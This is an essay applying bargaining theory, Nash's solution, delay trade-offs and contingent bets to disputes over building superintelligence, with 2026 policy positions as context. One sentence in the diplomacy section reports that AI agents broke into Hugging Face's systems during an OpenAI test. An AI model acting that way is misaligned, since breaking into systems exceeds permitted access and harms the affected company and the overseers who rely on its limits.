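# Bargaining and Compensation as Alternatives to a Yes-or-No Decision on Superintelligence

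## What the parties disagree about and what a bargain would replace

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, are working towards it. Heads of government, legislators, campaigners and the companies' own executives disagree about whether anyone should build it, and they mostly argue the matter as a yes-or-no question. A parliament could answer it with a ban, an electorate with a referendum or a ruler with a decree, and any of these would bind everyone to one answer. In a negotiation, the parties would instead trade over when superintelligence arrives, what its builders must prove first, who shares in the proceeds and who pays whom. Each may end up with terms it can tolerate in place of the answer it wanted.

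A single yes-or-no decision can leave the losing side with nothing, because nobody can opt out of the result. If the answer is yes, people who voted no run the same risk as people who voted yes, and they get neither compensation nor influence over how the work proceeds. If the answer is no, someone with an untreatable disease loses whatever chance of a cure superintelligence offered. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Voting also gives a mild preference the same weight as a desperate one, and no electorate has the authority to bind both the US and Chinese governments.

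### Four positions

Among heads of government, President Donald Trump comes closest to wanting superintelligence built soon. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that every major new technology brings challenges and that "superintelligence is no exception", and boasted that America was winning the race with China (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). But his administration has conditions. The White House expects leading developers to set up safety teams and outside evaluation by 31 December and internal controls by 31 January 2027, though nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed these deadlines (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

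The heads of two leading companies want to build, but only after developers meet stated conditions. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they would cap how far AI may surpass people and loosen the cap as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a slower pace under law, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. This broad camp also includes the AI Futures Project, a research group that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First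 look*, and the signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, who want a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the work is safe and the public consents.

A third position is to build only under joint control, so that no single company or country decides alone. Few politicians hold it outright. The nearest official text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which 22 leaders ask UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. This falls well short of jointly owning or running the systems, and the leaders do not mention superintelligence. But they want a say, and many governments fear being left behind while two countries race.

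The last group would never build superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in the US Congress in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and commit the United States to seeking a ban everywhere else. The bill sets a much lower threshold than the definition at the head of this section and would outlaw systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, also argues for a prohibition in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

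The difference between "never" and "not on these terms" is less clear than the slogans suggest. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, as calling a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". On the other side, Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. An objector, meaning a state, group or person who opposes building superintelligence or building it on the terms offered, may therefore be open to better terms. Some objectors are not, and public declarations don't reliably show which ones are.

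### Beliefs and values

The parties disagree partly about facts. Scholz believes that on the current path the most likely outcome is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Amodei believes that with the right choices the risks can become very small. Trump likens the warnings to forecasts of climate disaster and dismisses both. According to Borenstein's summary, a UN scientific panel sees a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, give no probability, but they told the prime minister in a letter that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

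These statements could both be correct, because Scholz is talking about the current path and Amodei about a path with the right choices. The distinction matters for negotiation because an agreement could change those choices.

The parties also disagree about the benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank critical of the AI race, argues in *Statement* (2026) that controllable AI tools could cure diseases and drive discovery without the systems that companies are racing to build. If Aguirre is right, the sick would lose far less by forgoing superintelligence than Amodei fears. The parties disagree, too, about what happens when one party abstains. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build superintelligence first, whereas Sanders and Casar count on treaties and export controls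 to stop everyone.

Evidence could in principle settle all of this, but not a disagreement about values. To use invented figures, two people could agree on every fact, including that superintelligence built now has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, that ten more years of safety work would cut the chance to 1 per cent, and that if things go well the technology will prevent most deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so waiting ten years means roughly 600 million deaths. Building now adds four percentage points of risk for some 8 billion people, or 320 million expected deaths. Someone who cares only about saving people alive today should build now if superintelligence would prevent more than about 53 per cent of those 600 million deaths. Someone who also counts all the generations that extinction would prevent from being born should wait, because the expected loss from building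 now is then vastly larger.

People also differ over whether human life should stay much as it is. LaCasse reports that King Charles, speaking as AI companies signed a set of principles, hoped that "humanity, as part of nature, remains sacred". Altman and Brockman would let AI's limits rise as human capabilities grow, which leaves room for humanity to change a good deal. Proof that superintelligence is safe would not reassure someone who opposes such change, because it would bring the change closer.

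Research and debate can narrow disagreements about the odds, and a vote can override disagreements about ideals without resolving them. The parties can reach a deal without agreeing on either, as long as each prefers the deal to what would happen without one.

### Fallbacks, surplus and who pays

A dispute between neighbours illustrates the basic terms of bargaining. A homeowner wants to add a storey that would shade the neighbour's garden. The storey is worth £30,000 to the homeowner, and the neighbour values the harm from the shade at £10,000. Local law lets the neighbour veto the work, so nothing gets built unless they agree. A party's *fallback* is what it expects to get without an agreement. The homeowner offers £18,000 for consent. This is a *side payment*, meaning money, technology or another benefit that one party gives another in return for agreement. If the neighbour accepts, the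 homeowner ends up £12,000 above the fallback and the neighbour £8,000 above it. Their combined gain of £20,000 is the *surplus*. The deal is also a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, as each of them judges it. Any payment between £10,000 and £30,000 would leave both better off, and theorists have formulas for choosing among these payments.

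The payment goes the other way if the homeowner already has permission to build and the shade would do £40,000 of harm to the neighbour, a keen gardener. The fallback is then that the storey is built and the garden is shaded. The neighbour can offer the homeowner £35,000 not to build, and both will again do better than their fallbacks. Many people would find it unfair that the person facing the harm pays, but the deal is still a Pareto improvement, because that is judged against the fallback, whether or not the fallback was just.

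The parties can also negotiate the plan itself. A lower storey, set back from the boundary, might be worth £27,000 to the homeowner and do only £2,000 of harm to the neighbour. If the neighbour has a veto, that design creates a surplus of £25,000, compared with £20,000 for the original. With superintelligence, the parties could similarly adjust the pace and conditions.

Compensation could run in either direction there as well. Builders could compensate the people they put at risk with cash, shares of ownership or access to the technology. The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call asked for something similar when they insisted that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Alternatively, those who want restraint could compensate would-be builders for waiting, though not necessarily with money. Amodei argues that companies could slow down together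 without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead, which amounts to treating rivals' restraint as compensation for one's own.

Buying a delay with cash alone would take a lot of money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that while Anthropic was calling for a slower pace, it was also preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion. That figure gives some idea of the hopes a payment for delay would have to compete with. It is a poor guide to how much the company would accept, because it was meant for investors and Anthropic had every reason to make it large.

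### Where diplomacy stood in early December 2026

Who would pay whom depends on what would happen without a bargain, and therefore on what governments have already agreed. As of late 2026, they had agreed on little despite much activity.

Much of that activity began at the UN General Assembly in September. Over the summer, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. The Finnish and Norwegian call appeared on 21 September, with signatories from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), 26 countries had joined by 25 September, but neither the United States nor China was among them. On 22 September Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and less than an hour later Trump said that the United States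 "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Altman and Amodei, who head two leading American AI companies, briefed the Security Council in favour of international cooperation, a position closer to Guterres's than to Trump's.

Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauded these steps, but he wants Washington to go further and coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. The hotline would not require either government to build less AI.

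On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), promising common evaluation methods, incident reports and mechanisms for shutting models down. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power, as *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. For an objector, the more basic shortcoming is that the declaration treats the question of whether to build as closed, since the signatories begin from a "shared interest and common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence".

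The most ambitious plan still under consideration is the Manchester Compact, which Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed on 30 November. He wants it agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists its four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts check their work, and AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants this international agreement before any dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The obstacles are American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from the companies, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting.

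Of these initiatives, only the Sanders and Casar bill would decide the yes-or-no question directly. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will lead the next Congress, but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. An American law also would not by itself stop a Chinese laboratory from building superintelligence.

No agreement yet settles whether anyone may build superintelligence, or on what terms, and without one a few firms and states will continue developing it. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. An objector who turns down every offer in 2027 should expect development to continue, probably faster, rather than a world without superintelligence.

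## How the terms of a bargain are calculated

In the neighbours' dispute, many payments would leave both better off, so mutual gain alone does not determine the price. The oldest formula in common use for choosing a payment comes from the mathematician John Nash. It applies equally well to a builder and an objector bargaining over superintelligence, provided someone can put numbers on how much each side values each outcome.

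### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described a negotiation between two parties using only a *feasible set* and a fallback. The feasible set contains every outcome the parties could reach together, written as a pair of numbers for how much each of them values it. The fallback is the pair for what happens if they fail to agree. Nothing else about the negotiation enters the calculation, including whose cause is better.

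The numbers are *utilities*, and they carry more information than a ranking. If someone would be equally happy with a guaranteed outcome or a coin toss between the best result (100) and the worst (0), that outcome has a utility of 50. The choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Nash's solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks, (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities from the fallback. If each extra pound is always worth the same to the neighbours, gains can be measured in pounds instead of utility. The homeowner's offer of £18,000 then gives gains of £12,000 and £8,000, with a product of 96 million. A payment of £20,000 gives each neighbour £10,000, with a product of 100 million, the largest possible. Whenever the parties can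 pay each other in money that both value in this way, Nash's solution splits the surplus equally.

Nash started from conditions that any reasonable solution ought to meet and proved that only maximising the product meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out four. No other available deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. If the problem is the same for both parties, both get the same. Changing the units of one party's utility does not change the deal. And if the parties would choose a certain deal from a set of options, they would also choose it from a smaller set that still contains it.

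The proof starts by setting both fallbacks at zero and choosing units so that the deal with the largest product of gains is worth 1 to each party. No deal on the menu can have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between that deal and the first one would have a product above 1, the maximum. The menu can therefore be extended to a symmetrical one that still has no deal with total gains above 2. Since the longer menu is the same for both parties and they leave no gains unclaimed, each gets 1. The original menu is shorter but still contains that deal, so the parties pick it there too.

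Nash assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also considered only cases where neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. That assumption fails here because a company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to the result. Analysts can still use the formula by including the harm in the objector's fallback, but this leaves open whether a party could deliberately worsen the other's fallback. Hidden preferences or a third bargaining party also complicate the calculation.

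A bargainer who fears a breakdown in talks tends to get worse terms. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the tariff that the country will charge on EU goods. If they fail to agree, the country won't join. When equal changes in the tariff matter equally to each side, Nash's solution sets it halfway along the possible range. When the country becomes more averse to risk, the tariff falls to a third of the way along the range, which favours the EU. By the same logic, an objector who is unwilling to gamble on the outcome of a political fight will get worse terms than one who is willing.

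### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

The condition about long and short menus has attracted the most criticism. Suppose a builder and an objector both get 0 without a deal, each could get 100 by having everything its own way, and the only compromise is worth 75 to each. Nash's solution is that compromise. Engineers then invent a safer design worth 100 to the builder and 70 to the objector. The new menu is better for the objector because, for any payoff between 0 and 100 that the builder might insist on, the most the objector could get has gone up. Yet Nash's solution is now the new design, and the objector's payoff falls from 75 to 70.

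Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace Nash's condition about menus with a requirement that this sort of improvement not hurt the party whose options improved, and keep his other conditions. Only one rule meets all of them. It gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could gain over its fallback without pushing the other below its own, and makes that fraction as large as the menu allows. In the example, each party gets 75 before the invention and about 77 after it, through a lottery between the new design and the objector's favourite outcome.

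The difference could matter for superintelligence because safety research keeps changing which agreements are possible. An objector who expects to bargain under Nash's rule may have reason to resent a better safety technique, but would not have that reason under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. If money can move freely between the parties, the two rules give the same result, because each party's largest possible gain is the whole surplus and equal fractions of it are equal shares.

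### A builder and an objector

Suppose building superintelligence now is worth 100 to a builder and 0 to an objector, while never building it is worth 0 to the builder and 100 to the objector. If they can't agree, they compete through elections, courts and markets until one side wins outright. The builder has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so the expected value of this fallback is 60 to the builder and 40 to the objector. They could instead agree to build it later, under conditions, which is worth 80 to the builder and 70 to the objector. Assume they can also pay each other in the same units.

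Conditional development is worth 20 more than the fallback to the builder and 30 more to the objector, for a total surplus of 50. An equal split gives each party 25, so the builder should end at 85 and the objector at 65. Conditional development alone gives the builder 80, so the objector pays the builder 5.

If the builder's chance of winning falls to 30 per cent, perhaps because a ban has gained support in the legislature, the fallbacks become 30 for the builder and 70 for the objector, even though the technology's dangers and benefits are unchanged. Splitting the same surplus in the same way then leaves the builder with 55 and the objector with 95, which requires the builder to pay the objector 25.

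| Builder's chance of winning | Fallbacks (builder, objector) | After the bargain (builder, objector) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30, 70 | 55, 95 | Builder pays 25 |
| 55% | 55, 45 | 80, 70 | None |
| 60% | 60, 40 | 85, 65 | Objector pays 5 |
| 90% | 90, 10 | 115, 35 | Objector pays 35 |

Who pays depends on the fallback, and the merit of either side's case matters only through its effect on the chance of winning. The row for 90 per cent may come closest to the position in December 2026, when no agreement restrained the leading developers. In that row, the builder would reject conditional development unless the objector paid at least 10, and an equal split would leave the builder with more than outright victory would. Each extra percentage point in a side's chance of winning also adds a full point to its settlement. Both sides therefore have reason to spend heavily on improving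 their fallbacks before they negotiate, the builder by racing ahead and the objector by campaigning, and this spending reduces what they have to share.

Without side payments, the parties gain less in total from a bargain. At a 30 per cent chance, conditional development leaves the objector at 70, which is no better than the fallback, so the builder has to offer something more. Nash's solution is then a lottery with a 69 per cent chance of conditional development and a 31 per cent chance of never building. The builder ends at 55, the same as when it paid cash, but the objector gets about 79 instead of 95.

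People's fallbacks affect the bargains they reach less than the theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had volunteers bargain over a sum of money with changing opponents. The volunteers had unequal, randomly drawn fallbacks, and knew both fallbacks and the size of the sum. When the fallbacks changed, the outcomes moved only about half as far as predicted. A simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can explain this, but risk aversion can't. With half the predicted response, a fall in the builder's chance from 60 to 30 per cent would take the builder from 85 to 70 instead of 55. Laboratory volunteers may well be kinder to one another than rival governments or companies, so the full predicted effect is probably the safer assumption here.

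### Comparing one party's gains with another's

Adding the builder's 20 points to the objector's 30 assumed that a point means the same to both. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes two camps of theorists who disagree about whether it can. One follows Nash in treating each person's utilities as a private scale, so comparing one person's 20 with another's 30 makes no sense. The other treats utilities as willingness to pay on a common scale, and can then ask which deal has the largest total, gives equal gains or demands equal sacrifices.

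Nash's barter example illustrates the first view. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. These gains can't be compared to see who did better, because doubling all of Jack's utilities would describe the same preferences and lead to the same swap.

With superintelligence, this choice can change the answer. Suppose the objector has the survival of several children at stake and the builder has a fortune, and someone therefore multiplies the objector's numbers by ten. If the parties can't use money and the builder has a 60 per cent chance of winning, Nash's solution is conditional development both before and after the change. A rule that maximises the total switches from conditional development to never building. On the original numbers, conditional development scores 150 points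 and either extreme scores 100. After the change, never building scores 1,000 and conditional development only 780. Giving more to the party with more at stake requires comparing utilities between people, which neither Nash's rule nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's does.

Measuring gains and losses in money avoids the problem but introduces a bias, because a poor country may be able to pay very little to avoid a catastrophe that it fears as much as a rich country does. Parties can also exploit ambiguity about how to compare their gains. Nalebuff (2019) recalls negotiating with a company 2,000 times as large over how to share a saving of $5 million, and warns that when two ways of framing a problem lead to different splits, each side picks the one that favours it. A trillion-dollar AI developer could argue, for instance, that an extra dollar means little to it, so it should get most of the money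 to make the split of utility even.

### Fighting for everything, or settling

The worked example assumed that conditional development was good for both sides. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) explains how such an outcome might arise. In its example, supporters of two ideologies race to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), which will let the winner impose its values on the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that requires eliminating most habitats. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so the expected value of fighting is 50 for each side.

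The welfarists and ecologists could also settle. The welfarists might remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on, while keeping some of every kind for diversity. Tomasik supposes this would be about 60 per cent as good as victory for each side. Each then gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50. Both gain because they care most about different things, so each can give up what matters little to it.

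In an appendix, Tomasik applies Nash's formula to the same dispute, but with the ecologists having an 80 per cent chance of winning and the welfarists 20 per cent. Under the best available compromises, the ecologists get 100 − w²/100 points when the welfarists get w. Tomasik tries values of w in steps of two and finds that the product of the two sides' gains is largest when the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88 (solving the equation exactly gives 33.3 and 88.9). The welfarists gain more from the deal, about 14 points against 8, because the ecologists lose little from their first concessions, but the welfarists still end up with far fewer points. Tomasik regrets that settlements follow power but sees no way around it.

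A side that expects to grow stronger has a reason to hold out. Tomasik thinks the movement against wild-animal suffering could grow a lot and would not settle early for small concessions, but he also notes that the discount website Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less two years later. Waiting is riskier for opponents of superintelligence because even if public support for a ban grows, the builders' lead may grow faster.

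### When there is nothing to share

Some disputes have no surplus, most plainly when the parties' aims are directly opposed. Tomasik gives the example of a contest between an agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples, in which the first is twice as likely to win. The paperclip-maker values a guaranteed two-thirds of the world's resources no more than a two-thirds chance of all of them, and the same is true of the staple-maker with one-third. A builder who cared only that superintelligence should exist and an objector who cared only that it should not would be in much the same position, because conditions and safeguards would give the objector nothing.

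Even then, some disputes leave room for a deal. The homeowner and the neighbour had opposed aims about the extra storey, but one stood to gain more from it than the other stood to lose, so a payment could leave both better off. Risk aversion also helps, because a cautious party will give something up to avoid a gamble. And a contest usually harms both sides, as when two bull seals injure each other over a harem they could have divided. If fighting over superintelligence led both sides to neglect safety, avoiding the fight would create a gain they could share.

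Compromise also fails when each party considers half of the control less than half as valuable as all of it. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain and values it by the square of its size. Half the available matter would give this agent only a quarter of the total value, but a coin toss for all of it would give half on average, so the agent prefers the coin toss. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. But a government might have similar preferences about a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all other parties, because half of such a lead may not let it dominate anyone. Two such governments could still agree to draw lots, which would at least avoid a wasteful contest, but it is hard to imagine either honouring the result if it lost.

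Overconfidence can also prevent a bargain even where a surplus exists. In the worked example, conditional development was worth 150 in total. If the builder and the objector each believed they had an 80 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 80. Their demands would total at least 160, so no split of 150 would satisfy both.

### Delay as something to divide

The only compromise between building superintelligence and never building it is a lottery. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who toss a coin to choose between the park and the cinema, but no government would decide about superintelligence that way. A delay can be any length, so the parties can adjust it by a year or a month until both can accept it. To do that, they need some idea of what they would lose from each year of delay.

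In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates how risky launching superintelligence could be and still raise the life expectancy of people now alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably does what its makers intend, could prevent most such deaths. If people's death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live around 1,400 more years instead of 40. If the choice were only between launching now and never launching, a launch would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the number of years gained, and would be 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20.

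Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Each year of waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but about one person in 40 dies in the meantime. In the basic model, waiting pays as long as the risk of catastrophe is above (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400) and s the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If researchers cut the risk by a tenth each year, s is about 0.105 and the threshold is roughly 19 per cent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays, among others:

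| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay also differs between people who agree about the risks. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and the comfortable. His formula gives an estimate of the gap between two people who both believe that the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who can expect to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months, while someone who can expect another 60 should want to wait nearly 13 years.

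If each person's favoured date scores 100 and the other's scores 0, tossing a coin between those two dates is worth 50 to each. A delay of five years is worth about 72 to the person with 10 years left and 70 to the one with 60. Both do much better than with the coin toss because the first few years of delay reduce the risk fastest, while later years add less and less for the younger person and keep making the older one worse off. This is the same pattern as the ecologists giving up their insects, but here it arises from the length of the delay alone.

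The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the first AGI-capable system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, at 25 per cent a year for the next year and slowly after that, and the best pause is 1.3 years whether the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent. Moving a pause from an earlier stage to this one could therefore benefit both a builder and an objector, because each month would add more safety without lengthening the builder's delay.

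These figures for delay are based only on the interests of people alive today. Haggstrom objects to this in *Full speed ahead*, and notes that under Bostrom's model launching at once is sometimes the best choice even with a 95 per cent risk of doom. Bostrom says he has left the interests of future generations for later work, and that his results do not by themselves support any policy. Counting those generations would justify a far longer wait, so the parties would have a wider range of dates to bargain over, but they could still bargain.

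Delay is also divisible only for people who value it by degrees. An objector who wants superintelligence never to exist may regard a 15-year pause as most of a victory or as a defeat that has only been postponed. A builder may instead worry, as Bostrom warns, that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. A builder who expected that would demand far more compensation for the first year of waiting than that year's deaths and lost income could explain.

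## Bargains between parties who disagree about the odds of catastrophe

Two parties who are each too sure of winning a fight may never find terms that suit both. Tomasik suggests a similar reason why charities for and against gun control keep spending money on opposing efforts that cancel out, instead of giving equal sums to a cause both support. Each may overrate what its own money achieves. But disagreement can help the parties reach a deal if it concerns an event they can specify in the agreement, such as whether an AI model will pass a safety test. They can then sign a *contingent contract*, whose terms depend on the outcome. Each side accepts because it expects the outcome that favors it.

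In an invented example, a builder sees a 90 per cent chance that its next model will pass a set of safety tests, and an objector sees a 20 per cent chance. They agree that the builder may go ahead if the model passes and must stop for good if it fails. Going ahead is worth 100 to the builder and 0 to the objector, and stopping is worth 0 to the builder and 100 to the objector. By their own forecasts, the builder expects 90 from this contract and the objector expects 80. If they fought over the decision instead, the builder would expect 60 and the objector 40. Both therefore prefer the contract, although their aims are directly opposed and normally no deal would benefit both. If they agreed on the odds of passing, their expectations from the contract would add up to only 100, so it could not make both better off than fighting.

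Discussion seems unlikely to remove such disagreements, so negotiators will probably have to take them as given. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-month discussion of threats to humanity between specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records). Neither group changed the other's views much, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports an eight-week discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

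### A bet on the end of the world

The simplest contingent contract is a bet. Money is worthless after a catastrophe, so a pessimist who turns out to be right cannot enjoy the winnings. The optimist therefore has to pay first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives.

Suppose the optimist puts the risk at 1 per cent, the pessimist puts it at 30 per cent, and the optimist lends the pessimist 100 now. Leaving interest aside, the optimist sees a 99 per cent chance of being around to collect, and so wants a repayment above 100/0.99, or about 101. The pessimist sees a 70 per cent chance of having to repay, and so will accept any repayment below 100/0.7, or about 143.

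| Repayment if the world survives | Optimist's expected gain | Pessimist's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 8.9 | 23.0 |
| 122 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| 140 | 38.6 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 98.0 | −40.0 |

Nash's formula, with each party's gain measured by its own forecast, picks a repayment of about 122.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will soon destroy humanity, made a bet of this kind in early 2017. Caplan explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he paid $100 at once and that Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Doubling his money in 13 years would give Caplan a return of about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation, and he regards the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. If both men could earn 2 per cent above inflation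 elsewhere, the terms favour Yudkowsky only if he puts the risk above about 35 per cent, so the pessimist in the table would have turned them down.

The terms close many loopholes. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. The debt passes to heirs, and a third party acceptable to both men settles any ambiguity. But Caplan has no security for his money. That hardly matters for $200, but a builder who prepaid billions to an objector on these terms would be making an unsecured loan to someone who doubts the world will last until the debt is due. Locking the money away until 2030 would protect the lender, but it would also stop the pessimist from spending it before the catastrophe they expect.

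*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet in which Greg Colburn takes the pessimist's side. Caplan pays him $250 now, and Colburn repays an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030 if the world survives. The bet has less than four years to run, so Caplan would then earn at least 19 per cent a year. Before Colburn, nobody had offered to match Yudkowsky's earlier bet. Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, and he takes this as a sign that they don't act on their forecasts. But many of them may care much more about preventing the catastrophe than about having extra cash.

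The bets transfer money without changing the risk of catastrophe for the bettors or anyone else. The contract about safety tests can affect that risk, because whether the builder may proceed depends on the test results. That does not settle whether such a contract is desirable.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor, traditional country deciding whether to build a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. Some of its people consider their traditional way of life backward and expect the bridge to bring in enough goods, people and techniques to end it. The others treasure that way of life and expect only a little added convenience, because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if everyone agrees to it, and everyone does.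 Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that it gives the organisation no reason to build.

Mongin argues that a preference justifies a public decision only if there are reasons behind it. The two groups' reasons contradict each other, and the organisation has no principle for choosing between them. Their agreement therefore can't show that the bridge is a good idea, though it may still be one. The argument doesn't assume that anyone is irrational. The builder and the objector are in the same position as the two groups, since they accept the safety-test contract only because they disagree about the tests. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives a starker example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

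Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that rejects such agreements without rejecting every deal between people with different beliefs. Everyone involved must prefer the deal, and there must be some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. In one of the paper's examples, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, and each stakes a dollar. Both expect to gain, but the bet fails the test because no single belief about oil would make both of them want it. In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 90 per cent but won't risk her own money. Barry puts it at only 30 per cent but is willing to risk $1 million for half the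 profit. This deal passes because both would still want it if Barry shared Agnes's optimism.

If both parties share a forecast, a bet on catastrophe fails, because one gains only if the expected repayment is more than the sum paid now and the other only if it is less. The safety-test contract fails too. Given what each party would get without a deal, the builder gains only if the chance of a pass is above 60 per cent, and the objector only if it is below 60 per cent.

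The contract can benefit both parties if the tests reveal something they both want to know. Suppose a pass is good evidence that superintelligence would be safe, and going ahead after a pass is worth 90 to the builder and 60 to the objector. Stopping after a failure is worth 100 to the objector and 30 to the builder, who has avoided launching something dangerous. If both believed the chance of a pass was 70 per cent, each would expect 72, which is more than the builder's fallback of 60 and the objector's of 40. A condition that merely picks a winner, such as a coin toss or an election result, would not have this effect.

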